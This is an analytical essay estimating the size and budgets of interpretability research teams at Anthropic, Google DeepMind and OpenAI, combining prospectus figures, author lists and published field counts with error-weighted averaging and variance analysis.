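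These figures all measure what the company pays for compute, which may be less than the revenue it gives up by using that compute for research. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as saying that customer demand exceeded the compute it had available. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers. A chip that the interpretability team uses could therefore cost the company several times its rental price in lost sales, at least while customers are waiting. An estimate of the budget should use the rental price, but the lost revenue helps explain why a team might get less compute than it asks for.

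### What the prospectus adds

Press reports on Anthropic's prospectus mention no separate figure for safety or interpretability. Tom's Hardware groups the company's main costs into serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Spending on interpretability staff and their experiments presumably falls under research and development, along with the cost of training new Claude models.

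The reported figures put Anthropic's research and development costs for the first half of 2026 roughly between $5.93 billion and $11.5 billion. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for that period, so operating costs were $16.979 billion. Subtracting $2.38 billion for serving customers and about $3.1 billion for partner fees and marketing leaves about $11.5 billion, the most that research and development could have cost. The lower figure is the cost of research and development compute alone.

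The figure of $11.5 billion in six months is too high to be a useful upper bound on interpretability spending. A company with 100 interpretability researchers would have to spend $230 million a year on each to reach it. Multiplying a high estimate of headcount by a high estimate of cost per person gives a far lower upper bound on staff costs, even though both numbers are guesses.

The same accounts are more helpful for checking the cost per person. Anthropic's operating costs for the half-year were about $8 billion excluding the $8.95 billion of compute, and about $4.9 billion when partner fees and marketing are also excluded. For an average staff of 3,100, that comes to a little over $3 million per employee a year. That figure includes salaries, the share-based pay recorded so far, offices, lawyers and all remaining costs. An estimate of about $2.1 million for a researcher, made up of a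 $600,000 salary, 20% for other employment costs and $1.4 million in shares, is consistent with it, but an estimate of $5 million for the average employee before RSUs would be too high.

OpenAI offers no such check yet. Tom's Hardware reports that it filed confidentially for its own share offering and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, has ruled out a listing in 2026. US rules require a company to publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors, so OpenAI's first expense tables could appear in 2027. Google DeepMind's costs are included in those of Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose research budget also covers products unrelated to Gemini.

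### Grants and fellowships

Companies also pay for interpretability research by people they don't employ, such as the fellows named on Anthropic's papers. The cost of a fellowship includes the stipend, the compute and sometimes a payment to the organisation that runs the programme. An analyst can estimate this spending by multiplying a programme's advertised funding per fellow by the number of interpretability fellows named on papers, though this misses fellows whose projects never led to a paper.

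The time that staff spend supervising fellows already counts under people, so adding it separately would count it twice. An analyst who adds up spending across the whole field can also count university grants twice, once in the company's budget and again in the university's.

This term should exclude Anthropic's donation matching. Rijo quotes the amended prospectus as putting the programme's non-cash charges at $2.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. These charges are for matching employees' gifts to charity, and the reported figures don't connect them to the interpretability team, though some of the money may eventually reach interpretability groups outside the company.

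### A low and a high budget

Northlake, the invented company, does 26 FTE of interpretability work and has nine fellows. This example assumes that it pays what Anthropic pays and spends the same amount on R&D compute. Holding the number of people fixed shows how much uncertainty comes from costs alone.

The low budget uses a salary of $350,000, another 20% of salary for other employment costs, and $0.8 million in shares, for a total of $1.22 million per person. It includes enough compute for each person to run one $18,000 agent project a month, and $100,000 per fellow. The high budget uses a salary of $850,000, the same 20%, and $3.4 million in shares, for a total of $4.42 million per person. It gives interpretability a quarter of the compute that safety would get from a 6% share, and includes $200,000 per fellow and $3 million in university grants. The amounts for fellows and grants are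 assumptions.

| Term | Low | High | Difference | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $31.7m | $114.9m | $83.2m | 32% |
| Compute | $5.6m | $177.9m | $172.3m | 66% |
| Grants and fellowships | $0.9m | $4.8m | $3.9m | 2% |
| Total | $38.2m | $297.6m | $259.4m | 100% |

The high budget is nearly eight times the low one for the same staff, and compute accounts for two-thirds of the gap. Shares add $67.6 million to the gap, and salaries and the costs tied to them add $15.6 million. Leaving out shares gives a cash budget of $17 million to $209 million. This range is proportionally wider because compute accounts for even more of the gap.

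The true figure for a team like this is probably closer to the low end for compute. At $20 per terabyte a month, $178 million would pay to store the data for Gemma Scope 2 for more than six years. A team of 26 would struggle to use that much unless it regularly trained tools on the company's largest models, which it could be doing without outsiders being able to tell easily. Disclosing interpretability's share of safety compute would narrow the range more than any improvement in the salary data.

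A more accurate headcount would improve the low budget estimate much more than the high one. If Northlake turned out to have 52 FTE instead of 26, the low estimate would almost double, to $76 million, because both its pay and its compute depend on the number of people. The high estimate would rise by only 39%, to $413 million, because its compute is calculated as a share of the company's total and does not depend on headcount.

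## Combined estimates for each company and their error bars

Any of these budgets depends on headcount, and public evidence points to very different headcounts. Growth projections for Anthropic's interpretability team run from 18 to about 180, while two of the team's main papers from 2026 have at most 30 different authors between them. A weighted average uses more of the evidence than picking the most convincing figure, as long as the analyst is honest about how far wrong each figure could be.

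### Averaging signals that disagree

It helps to set a minimum and maximum team size before averaging the estimates. The minimum is the number of different employees whom public evidence places on the team in the past 12 months, and the maximum is the size of the company's entire research staff. The analyst should drop any estimate outside this range, because giving it even a small weight would add a known error to the average.

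The profile count for Anthropic is too low to include in the combined estimate. Schons and colleagues estimated that Anthropic had nine machine learning researchers, but a single Anthropic interpretability paper from July 2026 has 16 authors. The profile counts for Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia were also implausibly low.

The average works on logarithms because headcount errors are usually proportional. Someone who estimates 40 people with an error factor of 2 means 20 to 80. The upper part of that range is twice as long as the lower part, but on a logarithmic scale the two are equal. Each estimate then gets a weight that depends on its error factor:

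weight = 1 ÷ (ln of the error factor)²

The logarithm of the combined estimate is the weighted average of the separate logarithms. The logarithm of the combined error factor is 1 divided by the square root of the total weight. Suppose an author list suggests 40 people with a factor of 1.5, and a growth projection suggests 70 with a factor of 2:

| | Estimate | Error factor | ln of estimate | ln of factor | Weight |
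|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author list | 40 | 1.5 | 3.69 | 0.405 | 6.08 |
| Growth projection | 70 | 2 | 4.25 | 0.693 | 2.08 |
| Combined | 46 | 1.42 | 3.83 | 0.350 | 8.16 |

Dividing and multiplying 46 by 1.42 gives a range of 32 to 65. The estimate of 46 is much closer to 40 than to 70 because the author list has three-quarters of the weight.

The error factors are judgements, but they should mean the same thing for every signal. A reasonable convention is to choose each factor so that the true number falls inside the range about four times in five. Analysts can check their factors against past cases where the team's size was known. When Anthropic's team had 18 members, four ways of reading its author lists gave estimates from 12 to 39, so a factor below 2 is hard to justify for an author list unless the analyst knows a lot about the people on it.

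### Why the range is often too narrow

The formula assumes that the errors in the two signals have nothing to do with each other. If they tend to be wrong in the same direction, the second signal tells the analyst less than the formula supposes. For the same two estimates and the same weights, the range widens as the correlation between their errors rises:

| Correlation between the errors | Combined error factor | Range |
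|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.42 | 32 to 65 |
| 0.5 | 1.52 | 30 to 70 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 29 to 74 |

In the last row the combined estimate is less certain than the author list was on its own.

The most common fault that methods share is relying on public names, because many of the people missing from author lists are probably missing from profile searches too. If a team has 60 members and both methods miss the same 20, both will give estimates near 40, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The same problem arises when both methods count only the named team, because their agreement doesn't show that either count is a good estimate of the company's overall interpretability effort.

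The analyst can correct for this by combining the signals as usual and then adding the shared error once. If unseen staff could make both estimates wrong by a factor of 1.5, the natural logarithm of the total factor is √(0.350² + 0.405²), or 0.535. The total factor is therefore 1.71, and the range becomes 27 to 79. This range still treats the error as equally likely in either direction, but unseen staff can only make a count too low, so the analyst should also move the range upwards.

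The formula also fails to account for disagreement between estimates. Combining estimates of 18 and 180, each with an error factor of 1.3, gives 57 with a range of 47 to 69, which excludes both original estimates. At least one of the error factors must have been far too small, and averaging the estimates doesn't show which one.

### Anthropic

The estimates below are for 30 September 2026, the date of Anthropic's latest known workforce figure. The estimate for Anthropic's interpretability team still starts from the 18 members it had in June 2024.

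| Assumption from June 2024 | Multiplier | Size on 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 1 | 18 |
| Growth at the rate in the hiring plan (39%), reached each year | 2.1 | 38 |
| The same rate, reached every six months | 4.5 | 82 |
| Growth with the company | 10 | 180 |

The team is unlikely to have stayed at 18, because Anthropic described it as "growing quickly" when it published that figure and was still advertising for researchers and engineers in 2026. It is about as unlikely to have grown in proportion to the company, since that would mean a net gain of roughly six people every month, and the June 2024 plan was for at least seven hires in total.

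The hiring plan gives an estimate in between, but it has no deadline, and the estimate more than doubles depending on whether we assume a year or six months. The midpoint of 18 and 180 on a logarithmic scale is 57, which is also very close to the midpoint of 38 and 82. So 57 with a factor of 3.2 is a fair summary of the projections. The factor has to be large because we don't know how much hiring happened in the two years between the evidence and the date of the estimate.

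Author lists from 2026 suggest a smaller team. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., July 2026) introduced a method for finding the concepts a model is ready to put into words. Liang (2026) names its 16 authors in slides with the same title. At least six of them, including Joshua Batson, Jack Lindsey and Subhash Kantamneni, also co-wrote the paper on natural language autoencoders (Fraser-Taliente et al., May 2026), which has 20 authors.

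Anthropic's interpretability team has at least six members, if signing two of its main papers in one year is enough to confirm that someone belongs to it. The upper limit is the size of Anthropic's research staff, which is an unknown but large share of its 5,300 employees. These limits are too far apart to rule out any of the projections.

The two 2026 papers have at most 30 different authors, but Transformer Circuits Thread lists five other items between December 2025 and the end of June 2026, including a paper on how Claude represents emotions and a tool for visualising attention heads. If a merged author list for the whole year had 50 names, the ratio from 2023 and 2024 (39 authors for 18 members) would imply a team of 23. The 50 is a guess and the ratio is two years old, so the error bar on this estimate should be at least a factor of 2.5.

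Combining the estimates of 57 (uncertain by a factor of 3.2) and 23 (uncertain by a factor of 2.5) gives 33, with a range of 16 to 67. A team that has kept recruiting since it had 18 members is unlikely to have fewer now, so the lower end should be about 20. The upper end should also be higher, because both estimates start from the same figure of 18 and neither would reflect a wave of engineers hired to build monitors. The adjusted range is 20 to 80, with a midpoint of 40 on a logarithmic scale.

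The team's output is a weak check on this. Transformer Circuits Thread lists eight publications in the 12 months before Anthropic stated the team's size, and 19 in the 12 months to 6 July 2026. The team would now have about 43 people if each member still publishes at the same rate, or about 21 if AI agents have doubled each member's output. Twelve of the 19 came out before December 2025, so the team seems to have been publishing less often while its priorities were moving towards monitoring and investigations.

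Estimating Anthropic's total interpretability effort from the size of its interpretability team requires guessing how much other teams contribute. Author lists don't show this, because a co-author from outside the team may have helped for a week or a year. The July 2026 paper also includes safety audits and a new way of training models, either of which could have involved staff from alignment or training teams. The interpretability team also spends some of its own time reading logs rather than doing interpretability research.

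We can reasonably assume that total effort is one to two times the team's size. Multiplying 40 by the geometric midpoint of that range, 1.41, and combining the two error factors gives about 57 FTE, with a range of roughly 25 to 125.

### Google DeepMind

Eight people signed the team's December 2025 post. Excluding Arthur Conmy and Josh Engels leaves six, which is the minimum estimate for September 2026.

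The size of the company's wider safety teams is a more useful upper bound on its interpretability headcount than the size of its entire research staff. The safety teams had 30 to 50 people in August 2024. If they kept doubling every 21 months, they would have had about 70 to 115 by September 2026, and interpretability is only one part of their work.

Two signals give estimates in between. The 2025 author lists showed nine people, but a team of up to 20 could have produced the same lists, so the first estimate is about 13 people, within a factor of 1.5. The second applies interpretability's 24% share of safety papers, as counted by Delaney and colleagues, to the middle of the 30 to 50 range. That gives about nine people in August 2024, and 21 in September 2026 if interpretability grew as fast as the rest. The share of papers is a poor guide to staffing at any single company, so the second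 estimate needs an error factor of at least 2.

Combining the two signals gives an estimate of about 15 people, with a range of 10 to 21. Both signals rely on old evidence, and there is no record of whom the team has hired since. Allowing an extra factor of 1.5 in uncertainty for the age of the evidence widens the range to 9 to 25.

The company's interpretability effort could be larger or smaller than the team, because Nanda's group does some work outside model internals while other safety teams build and run probes. Effort could plausibly be 0.6 to 2 times the size of the team, or about 7 to 35 FTE. The middle of that range, 16, is almost the same as the headcount only because the two unknowns happen to offset each other.

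The range for effort is useful here because it makes some claims implausible, though a strict analyst might prefer to give no figure. For example, Google DeepMind is unlikely to have 100 full-time equivalents of interpretability work unless large groups elsewhere in the company do it without publishing.

### OpenAI

The evidence doesn't support an estimate for OpenAI. Dan Mossing leads its interpretability team, so the confirmed floor is one person.

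Any fuller estimate for OpenAI depends on author lists from 2023 and early 2024, which suggested a core group of about 11. If that group shrank in proportion to OpenAI's other safety staff in 2024 and never recovered, it now has about six people. If it kept its 11 members and then grew as fast as the company, it has between 70 and 140. The evidence hardly favours either scenario, so the range of 6 to 140 mostly reflects how little outsiders know. Anyone who needs to include OpenAI in a larger total can use this range if they label it as an assumption.

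Effort is even harder to estimate. OpenAI wants its chain-of-thought monitorability researcher to help develop new monitoring methods and apply them to its largest training runs. This work would count as interpretability if the methods read activations, but not if they read only written reasoning. Since the team size is unknown, multiplying it by some factor to estimate effort would add no information.

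Compiling a merged author list for OpenAI's interpretability papers from the past 12 months would take perhaps a day and would probably reduce the error factor from about 5 to between 2 and 3.

| Company, 30 September 2026 | Named team | Interpretability effort |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 20 to 80 people | 25 to 125 FTE |
| Google DeepMind | 9 to 25 people | 7 to 35 FTE |
| OpenAI | No estimate | No estimate |

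### The unsourced figure of 50

A wiki on AI risk puts Anthropic's interpretability team at 50 people in December 2025. The wiki marks this number as an estimate with no published source, though it looks much more precise than these ranges.

Another Longterm Wiki page, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, estimates 30 to 50 full-time equivalents (FTE) at Anthropic, 20 to 30 at Google DeepMind and 10 to 20 at OpenAI, again without naming a source. The first page's single estimate of 50 is the top of this page's range for Anthropic. The first page also gives a headcount, which would match the number of FTE only if everyone worked full time on interpretability.

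EA Crux Project's *Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the same three company ranges, but it seems to be an earlier version of the other page rather than a separate source. Large parts of the two texts are identical, including their mistakes. Both date Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* to October 2024 instead of May, Anthropic's work on tracing circuits to February 2025 instead of March, and Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 a year too early. Two people working separately might both make one of these errors, but they are very unlikely to both make all three.

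The revised page adds the interpretability company Goodfire and gives a higher worldwide total, but the ranges for all three companies are unchanged.

The spending figures in the same table do not appear to be separate evidence of team size. Longterm Wiki gives Anthropic an interpretability budget of $25 million to $40 million a year. Divided by 30 to 50 people, that is about $0.8 million per person at both ends of the range. The figures for Google DeepMind and OpenAI work out at $0.75 million to $1 million per person. It looks as if someone derived the budgets from the headcounts, or the other way round, using a standard cost per person.

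A second source adds information only if its estimate would have been different had the team's true size been different. A page that copied an earlier estimate would still have put Anthropic's team at 30 to 50 even if the team had numbered 25 in December 2025. The averaging formula doesn't account for copying. If an analyst entered the figure of 50 three times, each with a factor of 1.5, the combined factor would fall to 1.26 and the range would narrow to 40 to 63 without any new evidence about Anthropic.

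Even one wiki entry would distort the estimate a lot. The projections and author lists gave 33 people, with an error factor of about 2. Adding the wiki's unsourced figure of 50 with an error factor of 1.5 would raise the estimate to 45 and narrow the range to 32 to 64, and that figure would have three-quarters of the weight. It should have zero weight, because nobody outside the wiki can say what its error factor is.

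The figure of 50 may still be right, since it falls well inside the range of 20 to 80 and whoever entered it may have had good information. Chapman's formula, which estimates a population from two overlapping lists, also gives 50 if exactly six people signed both of Anthropic's 2026 papers, but it gave 53 for the team's papers of 2023 and 2024, when the true size was 18. An analyst who already had 50 in mind could easily take the first result as confirmation and stop checking.

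### Which errors matter most

Five kinds of error affect these estimates, and they differ greatly in size. For each kind, the table shows the ratio of the high estimate to the low one when only that error varies.

| Cause of error | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| Age of the evidence | 2.3 | 10 |
| Unseen staff | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Misclassification | 1.3 | 1.4 |
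| Chance | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The largest source of error for Google DeepMind is how the team is defined. Mistaking the 50 people in the company's wider safety teams for its interpretability team gives a count 5.6 times as large as the nine people on the author lists. For Anthropic, counting everyone who signed either main paper of 2023 and 2024 gives 39 people, compared with 18 in the stated team.

For Anthropic, the age of the evidence currently causes more error than the definition does. A new official figure would immediately remove nearly all of the error due to age, but the error due to definition would remain, so definition is probably the more serious problem over time.

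Staff missing from the public evidence are a larger source of error at Google DeepMind than at Anthropic. A Google DeepMind team of 20 could have looked like a team of nine, while the strictest count from Anthropic's author lists was 12 when the team had 18 people. The undercount may grow at both companies as more of the work goes into products and internal monitoring.

Misclassification is a small source of error in the table only because the estimates rely on lists that someone can check name by name. Anthropic's May 2024 paper lists 26 authors, and treating them all as team members was wrong by a factor of 1.4. Counting Conmy and Engels after they had moved on raises the Google DeepMind count from seven to nine. In an automated search of thousands of staff profiles, misclassification would be the largest source of error.

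Chance would cause some error even if the other four sources of error were eliminated. If each member of a 12-person team has a two-thirds chance of being listed on a given paper, the list will usually have between six and ten names. Chance is the smallest of the five errors and the only one that standard statistical formulas measure. Independent errors on a logarithmic scale combine as squares, so the largest ones make up most of the total. For Google DeepMind, the definition error accounts for about two-thirds of the total squared error, and eliminating chance would narrow the overall spread by less than 1%.

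## How much of the field's uncertainty comes from the companies

Anthropic's interpretability team could have anywhere from 20 to 80 members, and the evidence for OpenAI's allows almost any size from 6 to 140. Groups outside the companies are mostly small, and many list their members on a website. If the errors in the outside counts are small and unrelated to one another, the three companies cause most of the uncertainty about the size of the whole field, even though they may employ a minority of its researchers. Published counts of the field give reasons to doubt both conditions.

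### A list of 70 organisations

The most detailed public count of AI safety staff appeared on two online forums in September 2025. Its compiler summarises it in a comment on the forum discussion *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*. He had counted about 400 people in 2022, and his new total was about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTE), with 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy.

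The technical list has 70 rows, three of them for organisations that have closed. One copy of the post gives 604 FTE for the rest, and another gives 620. The compiler found the organisations through Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports. He then visited their websites. He estimated each number after checking the organisation's team page, LinkedIn and recent publications. He calls the result "an intuitive guess" and gives no ranges.

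Interpretability is one of his three largest categories. Its ten rows add up to 122 FTE:

| Organisation | FTE |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 |
| Goodfire | 29 |
| Transluce | 15 |
| David Bau's university group | 12 |
| Timaeus | 8 |
| Max Tegmark's university group | 5 |
| Tilde | 5 |
| Guide Labs | 4 |
| Simplex | 2 |
| Decode Research | 2 |
| Total | 122 |

Each organisation has only one category, so the 122 is not really a count of interpretability researchers. All 40 people at Anthropic are listed under interpretability, all 30 at Google DeepMind under miscellaneous research, and all 15 at OpenAI under language model safety. The 122 therefore leaves out Google DeepMind's interpretability team, although the compiler named it as an example of the teams he meant to include.

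The figure of 40 for Anthropic presumably includes its alignment researchers, since the company has no other row. It is therefore a poor check on the estimate of 20 to 80 for the interpretability team, even though it falls within that range.

The three companies have 85 FTE between them, or 14% of the 604.

### What readers disputed

One reader was surprised that the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so small. The compiler replied that he had worked from the companies' research agendas and publications, and had counted teams that work full time on safety or interpretability. He accepted that he might be underestimating fast-growing companies, and that staff who only sometimes work on safety could add a lot to the figures.

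Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 on the list. The company itself reported 30 to 50 in August 2024. If its safety teams kept growing at the rate it reported then, they had about 46 to 77 people by September 2025, so 30 was probably too low.

Readers also found errors in the rows for other organisations. The compiler had put the Center for Human-Compatible AI at 10 FTE, but a researcher there estimated about 18. The same researcher pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing. The researcher added that the list measured how many people work at AI safety organisations, while plenty of academics do the same work without calling it AI safety, and the compiler agreed.

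Apart Research, a small non-profit, appeared twice in the list, once with 10 FTE and once with 40. The compiler said this was a mistake and promised to delete one row. If he deletes the row with 40, the total will fall by as much as it would if he removed Anthropic.

The most serious objection came from a reader who compared the 2025 count with the one from 2022. In 2022 the compiler estimated that there had been fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but in 2025 he raised the 2016 figure to more than 100. The reader suspected that with each new edition the compiler finds people who had already been working on safety for years. If that pattern continues, the reader argued, the true current total is 50% to 100% higher than the count, or roughly 900 to 1,200 people instead of 604.

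Part of the revision comes only from a change in method. In 2022 the compiler assumed that each organisation had grown steadily from one person. In 2025 he gave every organisation its current size from the year it began, so his data shows Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in 2010. This inflates the counts for past years but doesn't affect the current one. But he also said he added more organisations, which supports the reader's argument. His older model had predicted 484 technical FTE for 2025, 20% below the new count, and that gap reflects both real growth and more thorough searching. An undercount seems likely, but comparing the two editions doesn't show how large it is.

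### Counts by line of research

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) organises the field by research agenda instead of by employer. The figure of 100 to 200 FTE for reverse engineering comes from its entry on that branch of interpretability. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information.

The review gives staffing ranges for 14 agendas that involve looking inside models. The low ends add up to 384 FTE and the high ends to 934. These sums are too high as a count of people because one person can appear under several agendas, according to the review's *Methodology* page. Neel Nanda is listed under five of the 14. The entries for "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" list the same ten people and give the same range of 30 to 60 FTE, so the reviewers may have counted one group twice. If the average researcher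 appears under two agendas, the total falls to between 192 and 467.

Comparing editions is difficult, but some entries in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) have a close match a year later:

| Subject | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| General reverse engineering | 100+ | 100–200 |
| Sparse autoencoders and similar methods | 10–50 | 50–100 |
| Concepts inside models | 10–100 | 50–100 |
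| Causal abstraction | 1–10 | 10–30 |
| How models change during training | 10+ | 10–50 |

The minimum estimate for sparse autoencoders rose from 10 to 50 in the same year that Google DeepMind's team cut back its work on them. Some of that increase probably came from better searching, since the reviewers spent about twice as long on each entry as the year before and included roughly 800 links instead of 300. They estimated that the field grows by around 20% a year, much less than several of these ranges changed.

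Adding all the low ends and all the high ends, which gives 384 to 934, also assumes that every estimate is wrong in the same direction. If the 14 errors are independent and each range is treated as a midpoint plus or minus one standard error, the total is 659 ± 87, or 572 to 746.

In 2022, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours more cautiously estimated that about 300 people worked in AI safety as a whole, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,500.

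### A count of safety staff at four companies

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column from 18 March, Olson (2026) compared the number of safety staff at four AI companies with each company's total workforce. The companies had declined to give her figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them.

According to Mint's version of *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It found 373 people working on safety at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. Arb Research's upper limits for the safety share of staff at five companies range from 1% to 5%, so the two sources broadly agree.

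Glass.ai deliberately searched widely, considering people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts and bug bounty participants, who report security flaws for a reward and are usually not employees. It also counted work on security and on protecting users' mental health, most of which is unrelated to interpretability.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all said the estimates were too low but again gave no numbers. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 for Anthropic "materially understates" how many people there work on reducing risks from advanced AI. Companies have an interest in saying this, but profile searches do tend to miss people with vague job titles, so 119 can't be treated as an upper limit on the size of Anthropic's interpretability team.

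The 119 is about three times the 40 on the forum list. Six months of hiring may explain some of the difference, but the wider definition of safety probably explains more.

### Why a few large errors can outweigh many small ones

An example with invented figures shows how the companies could account for much of the field's uncertainty. Suppose there are 40 interpretability groups outside the companies, and an analyst estimates that each has 5 people, with a standard error of 2. The analyst puts Anthropic at 50 ± 20 people, Google DeepMind at 15 ± 5 and OpenAI at 15 ± 8.

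When errors are independent, they partly cancel, because some estimates are too high and others too low. The combined error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. For the 40 outside groups, each with an error of 2, this gives √(40 × 2²), or about 13, compared with 80 if every estimate were wrong in the same direction. For the three companies, it gives √(20² + 5² + 8²), or about 22.

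| | People | Standard error | Variance | Share of people | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 outside groups | 200 | 13 | 160 | 71% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 50 | 20 | 400 | 18% | 62% |
| Google DeepMind | 15 | 5 | 25 | 5% | 4% |
| OpenAI | 15 | 8 | 64 | 5% | 10% |
| Total | 280 | 25 | 649 | 100% | 100% |

The companies employ 29% of the field's people but account for 75% of the variance in the estimated total, and most of that variance comes from Anthropic. An official figure for Anthropic's team would reduce the error in the total from 25 to 16. Visiting all 40 outside groups and counting everyone would reduce it only to 22.

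When a total is made up of many small estimates and a few large, poor ones, most of its uncertainty comes from the large ones, provided the errors are independent. This applies to other fields as well as interpretability.

But 280 ± 25 looks far too precise. It implies that an outsider can estimate the size of the field to within about 9%, yet the forum list gives 122 FTE for interpretability and the lowest sum from Arb Research's ranges is 384. The three companies can't explain that gap, since they would need to employ about 300 interpretability researchers to close it. Most of the disagreement must come from other organisations, double counting or differences in what each compiler treats as interpretability.

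### When the small errors do not cancel

Errors in the estimates for different groups cancel only if they have separate causes. But one person usually compiles the whole list, using the same websites and the same rule for counting part-time staff, so if that rule is too generous, it is too generous for every group.

Suppose the errors of every pair of outside groups have the same correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors that always move together. The variance of their total is then:

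variance = n × s² × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of groups and s is the standard error for each one. With 40 groups and a standard error of 2, even a small correlation has a large effect:

| Correlation between outside errors | Standard error of the outside total | Companies' share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 75% |
| 0.05 | 22 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 28 | 38% |
| 0.3 | 45 | 19% |

At a correlation of 0.1, the outside groups account for 62% of the variance. The correlation has a large effect because 40 groups form 780 pairs, and each pair adds a little to the total. The three companies form only three pairs, so giving their errors the same correlation raises their variance only from 489 to 549 and their share to 41%.

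A correlation of 0.1 corresponds to a fairly ordinary mistake. It arises if the analyst's method typically shifts every group's count in the same direction by about 0.6 people, or 13% of a group of five, on top of each group's separate error. A shared error of just over 9% is enough to make the outside groups and the companies contribute equally to the field's uncertainty.

The discussion of the forum compiler's 2022 count shows that shared errors can be much larger than that. A reader proposed lower figures for seven or eight of the non-technical organisations on the compiler's list. By the reader's arithmetic, these changes reduced the total from 93 people to about 42, before adding 13 from two organisations the compiler had missed. The compiler accepted some of the corrections and rejected others, such as the one for a large policy centre.

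The errors arose because the compiler had tended to count everyone who did research at an organisation, including those who worked on other subjects. The same problem came up in 2025, when a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said that perhaps a quarter of its 25 FTE were relevant. Most corrections to the technical list, however, were upwards. In both cases, the small errors cancelled less neatly than the variance argument requires.

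The 40 standard errors don't account for organisations missing from the list because the analyst has never heard of them. If the list lacks 20 groups of five people, the total is 100 too low, which is four times the standard error in the example. A reader of the 2025 count thought it left out dozens of organisations doing some safety work.

Some errors also affect the estimates for both the companies and the outside groups. For example, an analyst who counts only attempts to reverse-engineer models will get lower figures for Google DeepMind and for many non-profits. If the errors in the two totals have a correlation of 0.3, about a fifth of the overall variance comes from that correlation. This part can't be assigned to either group alone, so the companies' share of the uncertainty has no single value.

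### The unclear boundary around universities

Analysts also disagree about which university researchers to count, which adds to the uncertainty. The forum list has only two university groups under interpretability. Shay Cohen of Edinburgh and Mor Geva of Tel Aviv are senior advisers on the survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez and colleagues, but neither has a group on the list. The survey lists 27 authors, 18 with a university affiliation and only one with a frontier AI company affiliation.

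The field's history helps explain the omissions. Barez and colleagues write that researchers in language processing and computer vision studied the insides of neural networks separately, sometimes with similar methods. Many language researchers were training probes on model activations between 2016 and 2019, before "mechanistic interpretability" became an established name for such work. The two communities later moved closer together, but Barez and colleagues write that the field's scope is still changing.

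A laboratory that uses probes to study grammar passes the internals test because it explains what happens inside a model, so a count of everyone doing interpretability would have to include it. The forum compiler and Arb Research could reasonably leave it out, because the compiler wanted people who focus on safety or contribute significantly to it, and Arb Research was also looking for safety work.

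Search methods reinforce this choice. For the 2025 review, the compilers collected preprints with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, along with all papers by about 120 AI safety researchers. They added forum posts, conference pages and other sources, but could still miss a paper about grammar in language models. The 2024 edition says academic work is particularly hard to find. The compiler of the forum list also suspects, in *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, that academic safety research has grown faster than the new organisations he counted.

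Even the 2023 edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, is much more exact about a known organisation than about everyone else. For work on testing what models can do, it lists 13 full-time-equivalent staff at ARC, a non-profit, and "~50 elsewhere".

An invented example shows how far apart two reasonable definitions can be. Suppose that 50 university laboratories publish some interpretability research, in addition to the 40 outside groups already counted:

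| Laboratories | FTE per laboratory | Total FTE | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 that work only on interpretability | 6 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 that spend half their time on it | 3 | 60 | 120 |
| 20 where one student works on it | 1 | 20 | 140 |

Two analysts who agree about what everyone does get different totals if one uses a strict definition and counts 60 people while the other uses a generous definition and counts 140. Someone who doesn't know which definition a reader has in mind might write 100 ± 40. Adding more laboratories doesn't make these errors cancel, because the same definition affects every laboratory's count.

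An error of 40 people in the university estimate has a variance of 1,600, more than three times the companies' 489. Including the universities reduces the companies' share of the variance from 75% to 22%, even if the errors of the 40 original groups are independent. A university error of only 18 people would reduce that share to 50%.

An analyst can remove most of this uncertainty by choosing and stating a definition. If the total covers only laboratories that work mainly on interpretability, the example has 60 university researchers, and only the ordinary difficulty of counting them remains. A definition helps much less with the companies, because the analyst still doesn't know how many people work at Anthropic.

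### When company figures do dominate

The example was generous to the companies in one respect. It gave OpenAI's team 15 people with an error of 8, which is much more confident than the evidence allows. If every size from 6 to 140 is equally likely, the standard error is about 39 (134 ÷ √12). Changing only that number makes the companies much more important:

| Assumptions about everyone else | Companies' share with OpenAI at ± 8 | Companies' share with OpenAI at ± 39 |
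|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, no university laboratories | 75% | 92% |
| Correlation of 0.1, no university laboratories | 38% | 71% |
| Independent errors, university laboratories at 100 ± 40 | 22% | 52% |
| Correlation of 0.1, university laboratories at 100 ± 40 | 17% | 45% |

The claim that most of the uncertainty comes from the companies is therefore safest for a narrow count. The list of outside groups must be nearly complete, preferably with numbers the groups have confirmed, so that any shared error stays below about 9%. The count must also exclude university researchers or apply a fixed definition to them, and at least one company's figure must be uncertain by dozens of people.

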